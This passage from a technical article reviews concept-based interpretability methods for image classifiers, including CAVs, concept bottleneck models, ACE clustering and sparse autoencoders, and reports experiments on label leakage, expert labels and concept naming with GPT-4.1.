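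Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, because a single non-expert supplied each bird label and it is hard to tell a red belly from a rufous one. Still, GPT-4.1 reported the attribute in about 20% of the pictures that lacked it according to the human labels. Random mistakes would only make a CAV noisier, but a language model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it consistently mistakes rufous for red, more of its labels will not correct the CAV.

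De Santis and colleagues also tested whether bad examples cause GPT-4.1 to make errors. They replaced 5 of the 25 example pictures with pictures of a different attribute, then checked how often GPT-4.1 misidentified that attribute as the intended one. The false positive rate was 23.2% for pictures of the substituted attribute and 19.8% for other pictures, and they conclude that the effect is negligible. However, the test included only 293 pictures of the substituted attribute, so the result is compatible with an increase of up to about 8 percentage points.

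### Labels that reveal the class

Labelling every picture for every concept takes a lot of computation. Looking for each concept only in pictures of the classes it belongs to reduces this. VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model from 2024, does so with an object detector that searches pictures for whatever a text describes. For example, it looks for "black mask across eyes" in pictures of shrikes but not in pictures of gulls.

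Suppose the detector finds a concept in 40% of shrike pictures, and "shrike" is the only class assigned to that concept. Every picture labelled positive for the concept then shows a shrike, whatever the concept means. A model that learns to predict the label learns to recognise shrikes, and the final layer can predict the class directly from the "concept".

De Santis and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". To compare models fairly, they counted how many concepts account for 95% of a decision, where a concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight for the class. In one of their examples, the contributions to "great grey shrike" are 4.64, 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the other concepts add almost nothing. The first three concepts cover 94% of the total of 8.52 and the first four cover 97%, so the count is four.

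When labels were restricted by class, the model with random phrases nearly matched the original network's accuracy of 76.7% using only one or two concepts per decision. When the detector searched all pictures for every phrase, accuracy dropped substantially, and real concepts did slightly better than random ones. Searching every picture removes the leak but makes labelling slow again, and ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

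De Santis and colleagues avoid most of that work by labelling only about 1,000 pictures per concept, spread across the classes. Their real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random phrases when decisions relied on three to five concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. As with the completeness score, a large enough set of directions can recover the predictions even if the directions are meaningless.

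*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the restricted labelling, giving its detector only the concepts that belong to each picture's class. The same leak seems likely there, and repeating the training with random phrases would show how large it is.

### A few hundred expert labels

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small number of expert labels improves on machine labels. Its model, VH-CBM, starts from the embeddings of CLIP or of DINO, a model trained on pictures alone. It predicts a concept in a new picture with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives more weight to labelled pictures whose embeddings are closer to the new picture's. The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which Debole and colleagues used to choose the next labels to request.

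They began with 40 labelled pictures and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds. The table shows the average AUC for the concepts, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels used | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores (label-free bottleneck) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 340 human-labelled pictures, ordinary bottleneck | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
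| 340 human-labelled pictures, VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All human labels, ordinary bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary bottleneck model with 340 labelled pictures recognised the concepts better than both machine-labelled models. For skin lesions, the machine labels were almost useless. The object detector did well on birds, perhaps because bird attributes are fixed for each species, so labels that reveal the species also reveal the attributes.

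The label-free model's result for birds is the most worrying, because its concept predictions were slightly worse than guesses but it recognised the species almost as well as the fully labelled model. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.67 and 0.69. A developer who checked only the species predictions would not have noticed the problem. The comparison is a little unfair to the label-free model, because every model had to keep all the listed concepts, whereas the original label-free procedure drops those it learns badly.

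Labelling 340 pictures for 112 bird attributes takes 38,080 labels. This is 7% of what an ordinary bottleneck model needs for the same training set, but more than five times what TCAV would need at 60 examples per attribute. An analyst with that many labels may be able to replace the Gaussian process with a linear classifier fitted to the same embeddings, much like a CAV. The linear classifier did about as well as VH-CBM in two of eight comparisons, on faces and skin lesions with embeddings from DINO. VH-CBM did better in the other six, and its stated probabilities were more reliable.

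### CAVs from descriptions

A network that already exists needs CAVs rather than a new bottleneck. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, derive them from a text description such as "a photo of stripes". CLIP first selects 1,000 probe pictures, half of which fit the description especially well and half especially badly. Training then looks for a vector $v$ in the network's own activations that gives each picture $x$ about the same score $s(x)$ as CLIP does, by minimising

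$$\frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x} \left( \cos(v, f(x)) - s(x) \right)^2 ,$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations.

The two models' scores are on different scales, so the method first converts CLIP's scores. If CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a score of 0.26 is two standard deviations above the mean. If cosines in the other network average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the converted score is 0.70, which is also two standard deviations above the mean. For ResNet50, the conversion raised the resulting CAVs' accuracy on new pictures from 67.5% to 74.2%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary CAVs. Two further refinements raised it to 76.5%.

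All these CAVs were also trained on ten labelled pictures with the concept and ten without, although Huang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled data. The experiment therefore shows that a description can supplement a small set of examples, but not that it can replace them. Collecting more pictures may work better. With 60 per concept, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 87% for the same network, although they used different concepts and random pictures.

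LG-CAV has an even larger advantage on a second measure of quality, which pairs concepts with classes that have similar names and rates a CAV higher the closer it points to the direction that raises the matching class's score. This measure assumes that the network uses the concept to recognise the class, which is what TCAV is supposed to find out. In the network that recognises zebras by the savannah, a correct CAV for "zebra stripes" would have a cosine of zero with that direction, so it would be rated lower than a CAV contaminated with savannah.

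When a concept is specified by text, the analyst also doesn't see the examples behind it. If most of the pictures that CLIP scores highest for "striped" show zebras on the savannah, the CAV will partly represent the savannah too. The analyst should look through the highest-scoring probe pictures, which is quicker than collecting them.

Language models can generate their own examples, so researchers have to collect almost none. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this for traits such as sycophancy. A language model takes a trait's name and description and writes pairs of opposing instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, along with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions, and another language model judges whether each answer shows the trait. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean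 activations for answers that show the trait and for those that don't.

Both groups answer the same questions, so they differ in far fewer unrelated ways than striped and random pictures do. However, the answers that show the trait also follow an instruction to behave unusually, so the vector may partly represent playing a role. One could test this by computing a second vector from instructions to play a harmless character and measuring the cosine similarity between the two. Researchers still need to describe the trait precisely and check the judge, since both determine what the vector means.

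### ACE: clusters of fragments

Discovery methods begin with the network instead of a list. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the first to automate the search for TCAV. As Posada-Moreno and colleagues explain, it works through the pictures of one class at a time:

1. Cut each picture into segments at several levels of detail, following boundaries of colour and brightness.
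2. Pad each segment to a rectangle and enlarge it to the size of a full picture.
3. Compute the segments' activations and group similar ones into a chosen number of clusters.
4. Draw sets of random pictures as random concepts.
5. Run TCAV with each cluster as the concept examples.

For zebras, one cluster might contain patches of striped coat and another might contain patches of grass. Grass then appears in the results even if nobody thought to list it, which is the main advantage of clustering over a list of textures.

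ACE's first two steps limit what it can find. Enlarging a 20-pixel segment to 224 pixels makes a pinhole in a metal part look like a drilled hole, and cutting along edges removes the context of a crack or bend. Posada-Moreno and colleagues instead cut out squares, keep those that a saliency map marks as important, and tile each one to fill the picture.

ACE removes the work of listing concepts and collecting examples, but its clusters have no names, so someone has to look at each one and decide what its segments have in common. Naming concepts can also be difficult with other discovery methods. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) note in *CE-FAM* that the concepts found by CRAFT, which breaks activations down into recurring components, are hard to put into words.

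The final test also needs a more careful control than usual. Posada-Moreno and colleagues take the random fragments from every class except the one under study, so a cluster of fragments from zebra photographs is compared only with fragments from photographs of other classes. The CAV may therefore represent whatever zebra photographs have in common, such as their lighting, and score highly for zebras regardless of what the cluster shows. Random fragments of zebra photographs would be a fairer comparison.

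Discovery also multiplies the number of tests. Each class has its own clusters, so 25 clusters for each of 1,000 classes make 25,000 concepts. With ten runs each, these require 250,000 CAVs at a single layer. Testing 50 listed concepts at ten layers, with 500 runs per concept at each layer, would require the same number.

### Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for concepts in all classes at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $a$ from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, it computes

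$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D .$$

Each number in $h$ measures how strongly one dictionary entry is present. The rows of $W_D$ are the directions, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are offsets that training also adjusts. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second pushes most numbers in $h$ to zero by penalising their size.

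For ImageNet, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 8,192 directions for 2,048 activations, and an average of 39 directions were active per image. The network kept 96.7% of its accuracy when it used the reconstructed activations. By this measure, the directions miss little that matters for the predictions, whereas a hand-written list of concepts comes with no guarantee of such coverage.

Training an SAE took 5 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet and 5 to 20 minutes for the smaller datasets. De Santis and colleagues found no settings that worked for every dataset, so they judged whether an SAE was good enough by comparing several statistics and looking at samples of pictures. They then removed directions that were almost never active.

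GPT-4.1 named each direction after being shown ten pictures that activate it strongly, with the relevant area highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Merging near-identical names left 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, and the naming cost about $53 in total. Some names were doubtful. For photographs of skin lesions, GPT-4.1 named several directions after skin tones, probably because the highlighting covered the skin around a mole.

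De Santis and colleagues call the name of an SAE direction "only a hypothesis", so they have GPT-4.1 label pictures for each name and train a new concept layer on the labels, instead of using the SAE's directions as the bottleneck. Labelling costs $0.14 per concept, seven times as much as naming. After discovery, the procedure follows the usual steps of naming a concept, collecting labelled examples and fitting a direction to them.

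The new layer predicted the labels well, with an average AUC of 0.89 for ImageNet. But GPT-4.1 supplied both the training and test labels, so this result shows only that the layer can learn GPT-4.1's labels, which may be wrong. Using the open model InternVL3.5 for naming and labelling instead, with the same SAE, left only 1,768 concepts because it gave many directions the same generic names. With about five concepts per decision, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

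An analyst could skip the new bottleneck and use the SAE's directions as CAVs in TCAV. This would avoid fitting any CAVs, but 2,648 directions and 1,000 classes would require 2.6 million tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.00000002. Effects that a test of a few concepts could confirm may be indistinguishable from chance in a search this large.

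### Can discovery replace the concept list?

De Santis and colleagues provide good evidence that discovered concepts can be more useful than guessed ones. With about five concepts per decision, their model classified 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 58.1% for the label-free bottleneck and 69.1% for VLG-CBM with labelling on all pictures. Language models had proposed concepts for skin lesions that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", whereas a dictionary learned from the activations at least starts from something the network computes.

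The advantage depends on good names. De Santis and colleagues also tested DN-CBM, which gives each SAE direction the word with the most similar CLIP embedding and uses the SAE directly as the bottleneck. Its explanation for a great grey shrike included "kramer" and "flea", and the model identified only 38% to 48% of birds correctly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DN-CBM works only with CLIP's activations, while the other model started from a network trained on birds.

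The case against SAEs is strongest for concepts that someone can specify. The benchmark AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for two tasks on language models, detecting a given concept in a text and steering the model's output towards it. Subtracting means was among the best methods for detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt was best for steering. SAEs were not competitive in either task.

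Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in the same year with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept the negative results but point out that these concern concepts known in advance. Anyone who can describe a concept can collect examples of it, and a method that learns from those examples has an advantage over a dictionary built without them. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well a dictionary finds concepts that no one has thought of.

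The distinction is convincing, but it does not establish that the concepts an SAE finds are real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on language models with random weights received similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on ordinary models. A fair explanation is that even a random network preserves patterns in its input, so directions that respond to particular words are to be expected. An easily named direction may therefore reflect only the text, and nothing the network has learned. The bird experiment is another reason for caution, because random phrases matched the discovered concepts once decisions could draw on ten or more.

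A list with one entry is still the better choice for an auditor with a definite question, such as whether gender affects the class "apron", because a dictionary may split gender across several directions or have none for it. Someone who suspects an unknown artefact has more reason to start with an SAE. If a direction appears to respond to rulers in photographs of moles, they can collect pictures with and without rulers and test "ruler" like any other known concept.
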